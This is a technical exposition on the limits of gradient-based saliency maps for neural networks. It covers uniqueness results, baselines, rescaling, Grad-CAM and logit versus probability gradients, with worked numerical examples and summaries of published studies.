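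Two Lipschitz models can't have the same SmoothGrad map at every input unless they differ by a constant. If their maps match everywhere, the difference h between the models is constant after Gaussian blurring. Blurring with standard deviation σ multiplies the wave sin(ωx) by exp(−σ²ω²/2), which is small for rapid waves but never zero, so no wave is removed entirely. Fourier analysis, which breaks functions into waves, then shows that h itself must be constant.

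Blurring even has a strange advantage, because it makes the function analytic, which means that its values in a small ball determine it everywhere. Exact SmoothGrad maps from a tiny patch of inputs would therefore determine the whole model up to a constant, whereas plain gradients from the same patch do not determine the model elsewhere. This is possible because the noise has no maximum size, so every map depends slightly on the model's behaviour at every distance.

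The trace is too faint to use. For example, when σ = 1, the outputs of f and f + sin(10·x1) differ by up to 1 and their plain gradients by up to 10, but their SmoothGrad maps differ by at most 10·exp(−50), or about 2 × 10⁻²¹. Ordinary 64-bit floating-point numbers carry about 16 significant digits, so rounding would hide this difference in maps with values of ordinary size. Averaging over random noisy copies of the input makes the difference even harder to detect. The error of the average shrinks only with the square root of the number of copies, so detecting the difference would take more than 10⁴⁰ of them.

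Ye and Farnia studied a milder form of the same loss. They trained networks on two separate parts of ImageNet and compared the networks' maps for the same image. SmoothGrad made the maps more alike, and their upper bound on the effect of changing one training example falls towards zero as σ grows. Their bound on the distance between a SmoothGrad map and the plain gradient map grows in proportion to σ. They recommend smoothing for discovering patterns in the data, and less of it for debugging a particular network, because debugging requires maps that differ when the networks differ.

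### When gradient times input equals integrated gradients

The two methods gave the same maps for f because f has no biases, the constants that many networks add to their weighted sums. Without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number α multiplies every weighted sum by α, and each ReLU preserves this factor, since max(0, αz) = α·max(0, z). So f(αx) = α·f(x). Differentiating both sides with respect to x and dividing by α gives ∇f(αx) = ∇f(x), so the gradient is the same all along the line from zero to x. Its average on that line is the gradient at x, so integrated gradients from zero reduces to gradient times input. In such a network, gradient times input is therefore also complete.

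Hesse and colleagues prove a more general version. If f(αx) = αᵏ·f(x), then integrated gradients from zero equals gradient times input divided by k. For f(x) = x², gradient times input gives 2x², twice the output, while integrated gradients gives x².

A bias inside a ReLU breaks the equality. Let g(x1, x2) = 2·max(0, x1 − x2 − 1) + x2. At (3, 1) the ReLU is active and the gradient is (2, −1), so gradient times input is (6, −1), the same as for f. But on the line from (0, 0) to (3, 1), the ReLU becomes active only at the halfway point. The gradient is (0, 1) on the first half and (2, −1) on the second, so its average is (1, 0) and integrated gradients gives (3, 0). These scores add up to 3, which is g(3, 1) − g(0, 0), whereas the gradient-times-input scores add up to 5. Adding a constant to the final output, as in f + 7, doesn't break the equality, because it changes no gradient.

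Saturation along a line from the zero input also requires biases in the hidden layers. Without them, the output changes at a constant rate along each such line, so it can't rise and then level off.

The biases matter a lot in real networks. Hesse and colleagues trained three image classifiers on ImageNet with and without biases and measured the average relative difference between the two kinds of map.

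| Network | Difference with biases | Difference without biases |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 93.8% | 0.0% |

The small differences in the last column come from approximating the integral. Removing the biases lowered top-five accuracy, the share of images for which the correct class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes, by 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points. This makes the two methods agree with little loss of accuracy, but it changes the model. A network without biases always outputs zero for an all-zero input, and reducing an image's contrast by scaling its pixel values never changes the predicted class.

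### Why the methods usually disagree

Occlusion gives (4, −1) for f at (3, 1), even though f has no biases. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, rewrite occlusion with a zero baseline in a form that shows why it differs from the other two methods. Its score for coordinate i is xᵢ times the average of ∂ᵢf as that coordinate alone moves from zero to its final value. For x₁, the other coordinate stays at 1 and the ReLU is on for two thirds of the way, so the average is 4/3 and the score is 3 · 4/3 = 4. All three methods thus multiply the input by a derivative. Gradient times input takes the derivative at the input, integrated gradients averages it along the line on which all coordinates grow together, and occlusion averages it along a line on which only one grows.

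Gradient times input, integrated gradients and occlusion agree on every input if the model is linear, because its derivative is the same everywhere. Ancona and colleagues proved a converse using a property they call sensitivity-n, which a method has if the scores of any n coordinates add up to the change in output when we set those coordinates to zero. They showed that the methods they studied have this property for all n only if the model is linear, or behaves as if it were on the task in question. For example, n = 1 requires the map of f at (3, 1) to be (4, −1), which adds up to 3, but n = 2 requires a total of 5. No map can meet both requirements, because the effect of removing x1 depends on whether x2 is still there, and a map has only one score for each coordinate.

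They then measured how nearly each method had this property, using random sets of pixels or words of various sizes. Occlusion did best for the smallest sets, but its accuracy fell as the sets grew. Integrated gradients better captured the effect of removing many features together. For a very shallow network that judged film reviews, all the methods gave nearly the same scores, which suggests that the network added up the effects of individual words almost independently of their context.

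Plain gradients measure something different from the other maps, even for a linear model. Ancona and colleagues give the example of two investments, x1 = $100,000 and x2 = $1,000, that grow to a total of 1.05·x1 + 10·x2. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so an extra dollar would earn more in the second investment. But the first investment contributes $105,000 to the total, and the second contributes only $10,000.

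Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, describe all of these maps as linear approximations to the model. Each method finds the linear function that best fits the model on a set of altered inputs. The methods differ in how they alter the inputs and how they measure the fit. For SmoothGrad, the altered inputs are x + z, where z is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and the best weights w minimise the average of ‖∇f(x + z) − w‖². These weights are the average gradient over the noisy inputs, which is the SmoothGrad map, and they approach the plain gradient as σ shrinks to zero. Scaling the entire input by a random factor between 0 and 1 instead gives integrated gradients with a zero baseline. If the factor stays close to 1, the result is gradient times input.

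From this they derive a "no free lunch" theorem. However well a linear explanation fits the model on one set of altered inputs, there is another set on which its error is at least as large as the smallest worst-case error any linear function can achieve. So no method is best everywhere. But the theorem does not limit how far away the second set may be, so a user cannot use it to work out how much the inputs can change before an explanation fails.

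Their experiments are more informative on that point. They trained a network to predict life expectancy from 20 facts about a country, then altered the features that each method ranked as least important. The less the prediction changed, the better the method did. Occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input did best when the features were replaced with zeros, while plain gradients and SmoothGrad did best when random noise was added. A benchmark that deletes features by setting them to zero will therefore tend to favour methods that compare the input with zero.

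Han and colleagues advise choosing a method that recovers the model when the model is itself linear. For w1·x1 + w2·x2, plain gradients and SmoothGrad return the weights, while gradient times input, integrated gradients and occlusion return each weight multiplied by its input. Han and colleagues count that as a failure, but it matters little for our purposes, because a reader who knows the inputs can divide by them to recover the weights, except where an input is zero.

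In practice, explanation methods disagree considerably about the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

### Moving the baseline

Integrated gradients can also give different maps for the same input if we change the baseline. With a baseline of (0, 0), the map of f at (3, 1) is (6, −1). With a baseline of (1, 1), only x1 changes on the way to (3, 1), so the map is (4, 0). Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image as the baseline for photographs, and *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) also uses a vector of zeros for text. Both papers recommend a baseline where the model's output is close to zero, so that the scores add up to roughly the output.

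In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) show that a baseline can change unnoticed. They trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, then made a second network for the same images with values shifted to between −1 and 0. To do this, they replaced each first-layer bias b with b − w·m, where w is the unit's incoming weights and m is the shift added to every input. This cancels the shift exactly, so the two networks have the same outputs and gradients for every image. But their gradient-times-input maps differ, as do their integrated gradients from a baseline of zero. SmoothGrad gives matching maps for the two networks when it averages plain gradients. When it averages one of the other kinds of map, its results match only if those maps do.

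We can do the same to f by subtracting 1 from both coordinates. The input (3, 1) becomes (2, 0), the gradient is still (2, −1), and gradient times input changes from (6, −1) to (4, 0). This is the map that integrated gradients gave from the baseline (1, 1), because (1, 1) is the origin in the new coordinates. In the digit example, zero means black for the first network and white for the second, and we would expect a comparison with a white image to give different scores from a comparison with a black one. Kindermans and colleagues found that the maps matched again when they used the black image as the baseline for both networks.

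Using a black image as the baseline does not always help, though. Kindermans and colleagues define black as the smallest pixel value in the data, and this definition fails when the shift varies from pixel to pixel. They constructed a shift that made the gradient-times-input map of one digit resemble a hand-drawn cat, but was small enough to leave the digit visible. The cat also appeared in the integrated gradients from both the zero and the black baselines, although the network's predictions had not changed.

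None of this affects what the full collection of maps determines, as long as we know the baseline and keep it fixed. By completeness, moving the baseline from x′ to x″ changes the total at every input by the same number, f(x′) − f(x″). For f, moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 1) lowers the total from 5 to 4 at (3, 1) and from 3 to 2 at (1, 3). The split changes differently at each input, since the attribution to x2 rises by 1 at (3, 1) and falls by 1 at (1, 3).

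## What is lost between the gradient and the picture

Signed gradients at every input determine a model up to a constant, but people rarely publish them. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) describes a typical procedure for brain scans: take absolute values, blur the map slightly, divide it by its 99th-percentile value, and blank everything below a threshold. These steps make the map easier to read, but most of them discard information that further maps cannot restore.

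### Absolute values

The functions x and |x| are both small ReLU networks, since x = max(0, x) − max(0, −x) and |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). The derivative of x is 1 everywhere, and the derivative of |x| is 1 for positive x and −1 for negative x. A saliency map that drops the sign of the derivative is therefore 1 for both networks at every input except 0, where |x| has no derivative. But the functions differ by more than a constant, because they output −2 and 2 at −2 and both output 2 at 2. The map at 0 usually doesn't distinguish the networks either, because software usually returns 0 for both.

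We can do the same with any ReLU network f, because |f| = max(0, f) + max(0, −f) is also a ReLU network. Its gradient is ∇f where f is positive and −∇f where f is negative, so the unsigned maps of f and |f| match wherever f is not zero. In the running example, f(−3, −2) = −2, but |f| gives 2. If the output never crosses zero, we can first subtract a number c so that it does, then use |f − c|. So unsigned maps alone cannot determine a ReLU network unless its output is constant.

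Prior knowledge can supply some of the missing sign information. If we know that every partial derivative is continuous and never zero in a connected region, then each one has the same sign throughout the region, because a continuous function can't change sign without passing through zero. We then lack only one sign per coordinate for the whole region. Without those signs, we still can't distinguish x1 + x2 from x1 − x2, since both have the unsigned map (1, 1).

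Some of the signs lost by taking absolute values may be tied together. Let v1 and v2 be the model's derivatives with respect to x1 and x2. If the model has continuous second derivatives, v1 changes with x2 at the same rate that v2 changes with x1. Where that rate is nonzero, flipping the sign of v1 but not v2 would break this equality, so the result could not be a gradient. For x1·x2 with both inputs positive, the unsigned map is (x2, x1), and the signs must be both plus or both minus. ReLU networks usually don't meet these conditions, because their derivatives can jump from positive to negative at a crease, as the derivative of |x| does.

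For photographs, researchers often drop the gradient's signs on purpose. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found signs useful for handwritten digits, which are always white, but got clearer pictures of ImageNet photographs from absolute values. They suggest this is because the gradient is negative for a dark ball on a bright background and positive for a white ball on a dark background. *Guided AbsoluteGrad* (2024) also uses absolute gradients, to measure magnitude. Ancona and colleagues, however, left unsigned maps out of their comparison because these maps cannot separate evidence for a class from evidence against it.

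Llorente, Boal and Sánchez-Úbeda (2023), in *A matter of attitude*, kept the signs by drawing two pictures, one of the positive entries and one of the negative. A single signed picture shows a zero gradient as medium grey, which can look important. They then turned pixels black in order of their scores and recorded how often a network kept its original prediction as more pixels changed. For a ResNet-18 classifier of small photographs, the area under the resulting curve was 0.23 with the unsigned map and 0.11 with the positive map, so predictions changed much sooner with the positive map. When they turned pixels white instead, the area was 0.22 with the unsigned map and 0.12 with the negative map. Black and white are far from most pixel values, so the sign was informative about large changes to pixels as well as tiny ones.

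### Rescaling each map

To display a map, software converts scores to brightness. If it divides every map by the same unknown number, little information is lost. If the gradients of two models f and g satisfy ∇g = a·∇f at every input, for one fixed number a, then g = a·f + b, and two different known outputs are enough to find a and b. But software usually divides each map by a number computed from that map, such as its largest entry, which leaves only the direction of the gradient.

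The functions f and f³ then produce the same picture wherever f is not zero. By the chain rule, the gradient of f³ is 3f²·∇f, which points the same way as ∇f at those inputs. In the running example, the gradients at (3, 1) are (2, −1) and (150, −75). Dividing each by its largest entry gives (1, −0.5) for both, although the outputs are 5 and 125. Where f is zero, the gradient of f³ is zero, which could distinguish it from f. The function f + f³ can't be distinguished from f this way, because its gradient, (1 + 3f²)·∇f, points the same way as ∇f everywhere.

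All of these rivals are relabellings of f, which replace each output value with another and keep the order. A level set of f is the set of all inputs that give one particular output, like a contour line on a map. If f and g have continuous gradients that are never zero in a connected open region, the two gradients point in the same direction at every input, and each level set of f is in one piece, then g must be a relabelling of f.

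- If we move along a level set of f, the output of f doesn't change, so we are moving at right angles to ∇f. We are then also moving at right angles to ∇g, so the output of g doesn't change either.
- Since each level set is in one piece, g has a single value on it. The output of g therefore depends only on the output of f, so g = φ(f) for some function φ.
- If we move in the direction of ∇f, both outputs rise, so φ is strictly increasing.

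Someone who knew all the gradient directions could therefore rank every input by its output, but could not tell whether two outputs were almost equal or far apart.

*Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients* (2024) states a similar theorem without requiring level sets to be in one piece. It requires only that the region be compact and simply connected, which roughly means bounded, including its edges, and without holes. A U-shaped region whose two arms join below height 1 shows that these conditions are not enough. Let f be the height, x2, and let g equal x2 too, except in the right arm above height 1, where g = x2 + (x2 − 1)². Both gradients point straight up everywhere, but at height 2, g is 2 in the left arm and 3 in the right arm, so g is not a relabelling of f.

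*Learning Invariances with Generalised Input-Convex Neural Networks* (2022) restricts the network's form to guarantee connected level sets. An ordinary image classifier lacks this guarantee, so its saliency maps may not determine even the order of its outputs.

Min-max scaling replaces each score S in a map with (S − min)/(max − min), where min and max are the smallest and largest scores in the map. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes this method as widely used. It discards both the scale of the scores and their position relative to zero. With two inputs, the result is always 0 and 1 in some order, unless the scores are equal.

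The choice of scaling can change a study's conclusion. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) measured how strongly four models linked words to regions of a picture. The effect of interest did not appear in any of the models with raw scores, but it appeared in the two larger ones with three other treatments of the scores.

### Colours, caps and rankings

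Linear models show what information the remaining steps remove, because a linear model's gradient is the same at every input. In each row below, the two models have identical processed maps for every input. R and G are a pixel's red and green values.

| Processing | Two models with the same maps | Input | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max scaling | x1 + 2·x2 + 3·x3 and 11·x1 + 12·x2 + 13·x3 | (3, 0, −2) | −3 and 7 |
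| Largest magnitude over the colours | R + G and R − G | R = G = 1 | 2 and 0 |
| Capping entries at 3 | 4·x1 + x2 and 40·x1 + x2 | (1, 0) | 4 and 40 |
| Keeping only the ranking | 3·x1 + 2·x2 + x3 and 100·x1 + 2·x2 + x3 | (1, −2, 0) | −1 and 96 |
| Keeping only the top entry | 3·x1 + 2·x2 and 3·x1 − 2·x2 | (0, 1) | 2 and −2 |

Llorente and colleagues concede that taking the largest magnitude over the colour channels may seem arbitrary, but note that almost every later paper on saliency maps does the same. In the second row, R + G responds to brightness, while R − G responds to the contrast between red and green and ignores how bright a grey pixel is. Taking the largest magnitude hides this difference, so the map shows which pixel matters but not whether its brightness or its red-green contrast matters.

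A few pixels have far larger gradients than the rest, and Smilkov and colleagues warn that without a cap the picture may be almost entirely black. They cap scores at the 99th percentile. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, this hides the differences among the roughly 500 pixels where a small change has the greatest effect.

Some researchers keep only the ranking of the scores so they can compare methods that use different scales. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) replaces each score with its position in the distribution of scores for that image.

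Thresholds also remove most of the ranking. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* tried cutoffs up to the 99th percentile, beyond which the maps became too sparse to interpret. The pixels a threshold hides can together affect the output more than the ones it leaves visible. Suppose a linear model takes a 100-by-100 image and has a weight of 1 on 500 pixels and 0.1 on the other 9,500. A 95th-percentile threshold leaves only the 500 visible. But if every pixel goes from 0 to 1, the visible pixels add 500 to the output and the hidden ones add 950.

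### Guided backpropagation

The steps so far start from a correct gradient. Other methods change the calculation of the gradient itself. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) compares three rules for passing a signal R back through a ReLU whose input was z:

- The plain gradient passes R if z is positive, and 0 otherwise.
- Deconvnet passes max(0, R), whatever z was.
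- Guided backpropagation passes max(0, R) if z is positive, and 0 otherwise.

Guided backpropagation discards negative backward signals at every ReLU layer. The networks max(0, x1) − max(0, x2) and max(0, x1) − 100·max(0, x2) have the same guided map at every input, because the backward signal to the second ReLU is negative in both. However, their outputs differ. At (1, 1), the first outputs 0 and the second outputs −99.

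Guided backpropagation became popular because its pictures are sharp. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, showed that the sharpness can come from the input image. They analysed a network with one convolutional layer, followed by ReLUs and a layer that computes the logits. They drew all the weights at random from a normal distribution with mean zero. They proved that with enough convolutional filters, the guided map for any class is approximately a rescaled copy of the input image.

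A filter w is active on an image patch y if w·y is positive. Each active filter with a positive weight for the chosen class contributes a copy of itself multiplied by that weight. The active filters point in random directions on the same side as y, so on average their components at right angles to y cancel, leaving a multiple of y. Adding up these multiples over the overlapping patches redraws the image. The positive class weights have the same average for every class, so the choice of class makes no difference. The plain gradient also keeps the negative class weights, which cancel the positive ones on average, so its map is noise. This account is roughly accurate for a network with random weights.

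This proof does not cover trained networks. For these, Nie and colleagues argue less rigorously that the filters ignore some patches, such as those without edges, so the map recovers only part of the image. Their experiments support this. They used the trained classifier VGG-16 to make maps for two random classes on each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs. The plain gradient maps for the two classes differed far more than the guided maps did. They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The plain map changed considerably, but the guided map hardly changed.

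*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) describes a related fault in several methods that pass back only positive contributions, so that each layer multiplies the signal by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices turns every starting signal to nearly the same direction. The last layers, which decide the class, can then change little except the map's scale, and rescaling the map removes that difference. On VGG-16, one of these methods gave almost identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel".

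### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM passes the parameter-randomisation tests that guided backpropagation fails, but it loses information in a different way. It uses a convolutional layer's feature maps, which are coarse grids that record how strongly each filter responded at each place. The method, as defined in *Grad-CAM* (2016), takes the gradient of the class score with respect to each feature map, averages it over the grid to get one weight per map, adds up the weighted maps, and replaces negative totals with zero. It then enlarges the result to the size of the image.

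Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the grid, which discards where it was large. Suppose an image has two nonnegative pixels, x1 and x2, and serves as its own feature map. The models 4·x1 and 4·x2 have gradients (4, 0) and (0, 4). Each gradient averages 2, so the models have the same Grad-CAM map, (2·x1, 2·x2), at every input. Yet their outputs differ: at (1, 0), the first model outputs 4 and the second outputs 0.

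Draelos and Carin (2020) identified this problem in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* and proposed multiplying each cell by its own gradient instead. Their method, HiResCAM, gives (4·x1, 0) and (0, 4·x2). They also showed that HiResCAM and Grad-CAM agree at the last convolutional layer if the network averages each feature map before one final linear layer, because the gradient is then the same at every cell.

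Grad-CAM can highlight parts of an image that cannot affect the network's output. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, proved this for a network with one convolutional layer, max pooling (which keeps the largest value in each small block) and one linear layer. They set the linear layer's weights for the lower half of the feature maps to zero and drew all the other weights at random. With V filters, where V is more than 20, the expected Grad-CAM score at any location is at least a positive constant times (V − 20)/√V times the Euclidean length of the vector of pixel values in the image patch there. The expected score is therefore positive wherever the patch is not entirely black, including where the pixels cannot affect the output.

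The expectation is over random networks. For any one location, about half of these networks give a negative total, which Grad-CAM replaces with zero. Taimeskhanov and colleagues presented the theorem again at IJCAI in 2025 and illustrated it on a handwritten digit from MNIST. Grad-CAM highlights some pixels in the half of the image that cannot affect the network's output, but the network is untrained and the example is a single digit.

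Their experiment with a trained network is better evidence. They trained a version of VGG-16 on ImageNet in which the bottom 54 of the 224 pixel rows could not affect the output. The correct class was among its top five for 87.0% of images, compared with 90.4% without this restriction. They then made two sets of 100 images, each image showing one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the bottom strip. They measured the error by dividing the Euclidean norm of the map's entries in the strip by that of the whole map. The result should be zero, since the strip cannot affect the output, but Grad-CAM scored 22.7% on one set and 21.6% on the other. It did favour the visible part, since a map spread evenly over the image would score about 49%.

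HiResCAM did score zero, but it blanked the bottom 61% of the image, when only 24% of the image had no effect on the network's output. Cells in the upper part of the feature maps respond to pixels below them, and enlarging the grid does not show this.

Tests that delete highlighted pixels give mixed results for Grad-CAM. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reports that deleting pixels in Grad-CAM's order lowered the network's confidence much faster than deleting them at random. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) reports that Grad-CAM maps for two defect-detection networks did no better than a random order, although the maps looked smooth and plausible.

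Averaging can also help readers find a flaw in the model as a whole. *Introduction to Computer Vision* reports a test on a network that had learned to rely on a marker added to its training images. On images without the marker, the Grad-CAM map still peaked at the marker's usual place 92% of the time, compared with 56% for the plain gradient. This is a useful clue that the network has learned a shortcut, but someone using the map to interpret one of those images would look for evidence where there was none.

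## Classifiers: what gradients of logits and of probabilities determine

A classifier's saliency map can show the gradient of a class's logit, probability or log-probability, or of the difference between two logits. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) notes that attribution methods often don't clearly distinguish logits from probabilities. The choice of output matters even if we have exact, signed gradients at every input. The gradients of all the classes' log-probabilities usually determine the predictions completely, but the gradients of a single logit don't constrain them.

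A classifier with two classes, dog and cat, shows this. Its dog logit is the running example, f(x1, x2) = 2·max(0, x1 − x2) + x2, and its cat logit is x2 + 1. At (3, 1) the logits are 5 and 2, so the probability of dog is 1/(1 + e⁻³), or about 0.95. The gradient is (2, −1) for the dog logit and (0, 1) for the cat logit.

### A shift that softmax ignores

*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) points out that we can add the same function g(x) to every logit without changing any probability. In the softmax formula, this multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by exp(g), which cancels. But the gradient of each logit S_c changes from ∇S_c to ∇S_c + ∇g. Since g can be any differentiable function, we can give one logit almost any saliency map.

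For example, let g = −2·x1 + 5·x2, which equals −1 at (3, 1).

| At (3, 1) | Original | After adding g |
|---|---|---|
| Dog logit | 5 | 4 |
| Cat logit | 2 | 1 |
| Probability of dog | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Gradient of dog logit | (2, −1) | (0, 4) |
| Gradient of cat logit | (0, 1) | (−2, 6) |
| Gradient of dog logit minus cat logit | (2, −2) | (2, −2) |

The new dog map gives x1 a score of zero, although raising x1 makes "dog" more probable by exactly as much as before.

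*Is Discriminator a Good Feature Extractor?* (2019) proves that adding the same amount to every logit is the only change to the logits that leaves the softmax probabilities the same. This follows because log p_i − log p_j = S_i − S_j for any two classes. If the probabilities stay the same, so do all the differences between logits, which means every logit has changed by the same amount.

An ordinary network can contain such a shift without extra parts. *Beyond Softmax* (2025) describes adding the same constant to every final-layer weight that connects a given feature to a class, which makes that feature more prominent in every class's map without changing the probabilities. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, showed with a trained image classifier that a shared shift can completely change the logit maps while leaving the probabilities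 and the maps made from them unchanged.

The logits are part of the model, and the maps describe them correctly, which is enough for anyone who wants to know about the logits themselves. But most people want to know why the classifier chose "dog", and that depends only on how the logits compare.

### What logit gradients leave open

Suppose a classifier has two classes, dog and cat, and we know only the gradient of the dog logit f at every input. By the uniqueness theorem, this determines f up to a constant, but it does not constrain the probabilities. If the cat logit is f − 10, the classifier labels every input "dog" with probability 0.99995, and if it is f + 10, the classifier labels every input "cat" with the same probability, although the dog maps are identical in both cases. We can get any nonzero probabilities p_dog and p_cat by setting the cat logit to f + log p_cat − log p_dog.

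The gradients of all the logits determine each logit up to its own constant. Equal constants would leave the probabilities unchanged, but the gradients don't determine whether the constants are equal. Suppose we add 4 to the cat logit and nothing to the dog logit. No gradient changes, but at (3, 1) the dog logit is still 5 and the cat logit is now 6, so the predicted class flips from dog to cat and the probability of dog falls from 0.95 to 0.27. The original classifier predicts "dog" wherever x1 exceeds x2 by more than 0.5, and the new one only where x1 exceeds x2 by more than 2.5. No logit map at any input reveals this change in the decision boundary.

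The gradients of logit differences do not depend on the shared shift, as the last row of the table shows, but they still do not determine these constants. To find them, we need the probabilities at one input, which determine all the logit differences there.

*Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (Setpal and Liu, 2026) avoids the unknown constants by using a map with a known total. If a network's last layer is linear and has no biases, the entries of a class's HiResCAM map add up to that class's logit. Subtracting one class's map from another's gives a map that adds up to the difference between their logits. In our example, a total of 3 for dog against cat gives dog the correct probability, 1/(1 + e⁻³). So a full set of difference maps at one input determines the probabilities there.

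They also conclude that an image patch has no influence on the prediction if its entry is zero in every difference map. This is right for the features in that grid cell, but the pixels underneath can still affect the prediction through neighbouring cells, as with HiResCAM.

### Log-probabilities determine everything, with one exception

The gradient of a log-probability is

∇log p_c = ∇S_c − Σ p_k·∇S_k,

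where the sum runs over all the classes. Adding g to every logit adds ∇g to the first term and subtracts it again in the second, because the probabilities add up to one. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive equivalent formulas and recommend gradients taken after the softmax in most cases, partly for this reason.

Log-probability gradients also contain the information that logit gradients lack. Suppose two classifiers, with probabilities p_k and q_k, have the same log-probability gradients for every class at every input.

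- By the uniqueness theorem, log q_k = log p_k + c_k for some constants c_k. So q_k = a_k·p_k, where a_k = exp(c_k).
- Both sets of probabilities add up to one at every input. Subtracting one sum from the other gives Σ (a_k − 1)·p_k(x) = 0 for every x.
- If the functions p_k are linearly independent, a weighted sum of them can be zero at every input only if all the weights are zero. So every a_k is 1, and the two classifiers have the same probabilities everywhere.

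With two classes, the probabilities are linearly independent unless they are constant, and if they are independent, we can find them from two inputs. In our example, we find from the log-probability gradients that moving from (1, 3) to (3, 1) multiplies the probability of dog by 3.54 and that of cat by 0.065. If the probabilities of dog and cat at (1, 3) are p and q, then p + q = 1 and 3.54·p + 0.065·q = 1. The only solution is p = 0.27 and q = 0.73.

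The condition can fail. A classifier that always gives 0.5 and 0.5 has the same zero gradients as one that always gives 0.9 and 0.1. In a less trivial example, a three-class classifier gives two classes, say wolf and husky, equal probabilities on every input. Multiplying wolf's probability by 1.5 and husky's by 0.5 keeps the total at one and changes no log-probability gradient, but the classifier now always gives wolf a higher probability than husky.

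At any one input, the saliency maps of a probability and of its logarithm look the same after rescaling, because ∇p_c = p_c·∇log p_c and p_c is a single number there. But the two sets of maps over all inputs don't determine the same things. In our example, the probability of "dog" never falls below 0.27, so a second classifier could give "dog" a probability that is 0.2 lower at every input. Both classifiers would have the same probability gradients, but wherever the first gives "dog" 0.6, the second gives it 0.4 and predicts "cat".

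| Gradients known at every input | What they determine |
|---|---|
| One logit | That logit up to a constant, and no probabilities |
| All logits | Each logit up to its own constant |
| Logit differences | Each difference up to a constant |
| All probabilities | Each probability up to a constant |
| All log-probabilities | The probabilities, if they are linearly independent |

The drawback of log-probabilities is that their gradients are tiny when the classifier is confident. At (3, 1), the gradient of log p_dog is only (0.095, −0.095). Srinivas and Fleuret warn that noise from training can swamp gradients this small. They also note that rapid oscillations in the loss, even if too small to matter for predictions, can change its gradient a lot.

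### Maps for the predicted class only

Software usually makes one map per image, for the class with the highest score. If we had these maps at every input, and they showed gradients of logits, we would know the highest logit up to a constant. We would also know that the other logits are lower, but not by how much. At (3, 1), where the dog logit is 5, the cat logit could be 4.9, which makes the probability of dog 0.52, or −100, which makes it almost exactly 1.

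Log-probability maps again determine more. The highest class probability is a continuous function of the input, and the maps give the gradient of its logarithm, so they determine it up to a constant factor. If there are two classes and the prediction changes somewhere, the highest probability is 1/2 there, which fixes the factor. The maps and the predicted labels then determine the classifier. With three or more classes, they don't show how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. An image that is "dog" with probability 0.6 might be "cat" with probability 0.3 and "fox" with 0.1, or the reverse.

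The runner-up matters in trained networks too. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge, 2025) repeats experiments from a 2022 paper that recommended maps taken after the softmax. Apart from a scale factor, such a map is the gradient of the class's logit minus an average of the gradients of the other classes' logits, weighted toward the more probable classes. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves a similar formula for Grad-CAM.

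Eriksson and colleagues tested nine networks on ImageNet photographs whose pixels they had changed very slightly in the directions each map indicated. Following the logit gradient mainly raised the logit, while following the gradient taken after the softmax raised the probability and the accuracy.

They also tested a bird species classifier on pictures where it gave substantial probability to two species. On average, the second most probable species had 0.288 of the pair's combined probability. They then blurred everything except the regions that Grad-CAM marked as favouring the second species. This raised its average share to 0.461 with maps made from logits and to 0.759 with maps made from probabilities. The logit maps for the two species were nearly alike, presumably because both logits respond to the presence of any bird.

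Still, maps made from probabilities aren't always better than maps made from logits. In *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark*, Grad-CAM and related methods did better with probabilities, methods like integrated gradients did better with logits, and the results for plain gradients varied.

### How much shift trained networks have

Training needn't produce an erratic shared shift, even though any shift is possible. Many networks train with weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at each step. *Neural Mechanics* (2020) shows that, for each feature, the sum of its final-layer weights over all the classes then decays exponentially towards zero. Once these sums reach zero, the logits add up to the same number at every input. The shared shift then can't vary with the input, so the probabilities determine every logit up to a constant. The objection that logit maps are arbitrary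 is much weaker for such a network.

This could explain a result in Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), *DiffGradCAM*. They subtracted the mean of the other logits from the logit of interest before applying Grad-CAM, and normally trained ImageNet networks gave the same maps as before. If the C logits always add up to a constant, this subtraction only multiplies the gradient by C/(C − 1), and rescaling the map removes that factor. Piland and colleagues instead argue that the logit gradients must cancel because the softmax outputs add up to one, but that only forces the probability gradients to cancel. In our example, the logit gradients add up to (2, 0).

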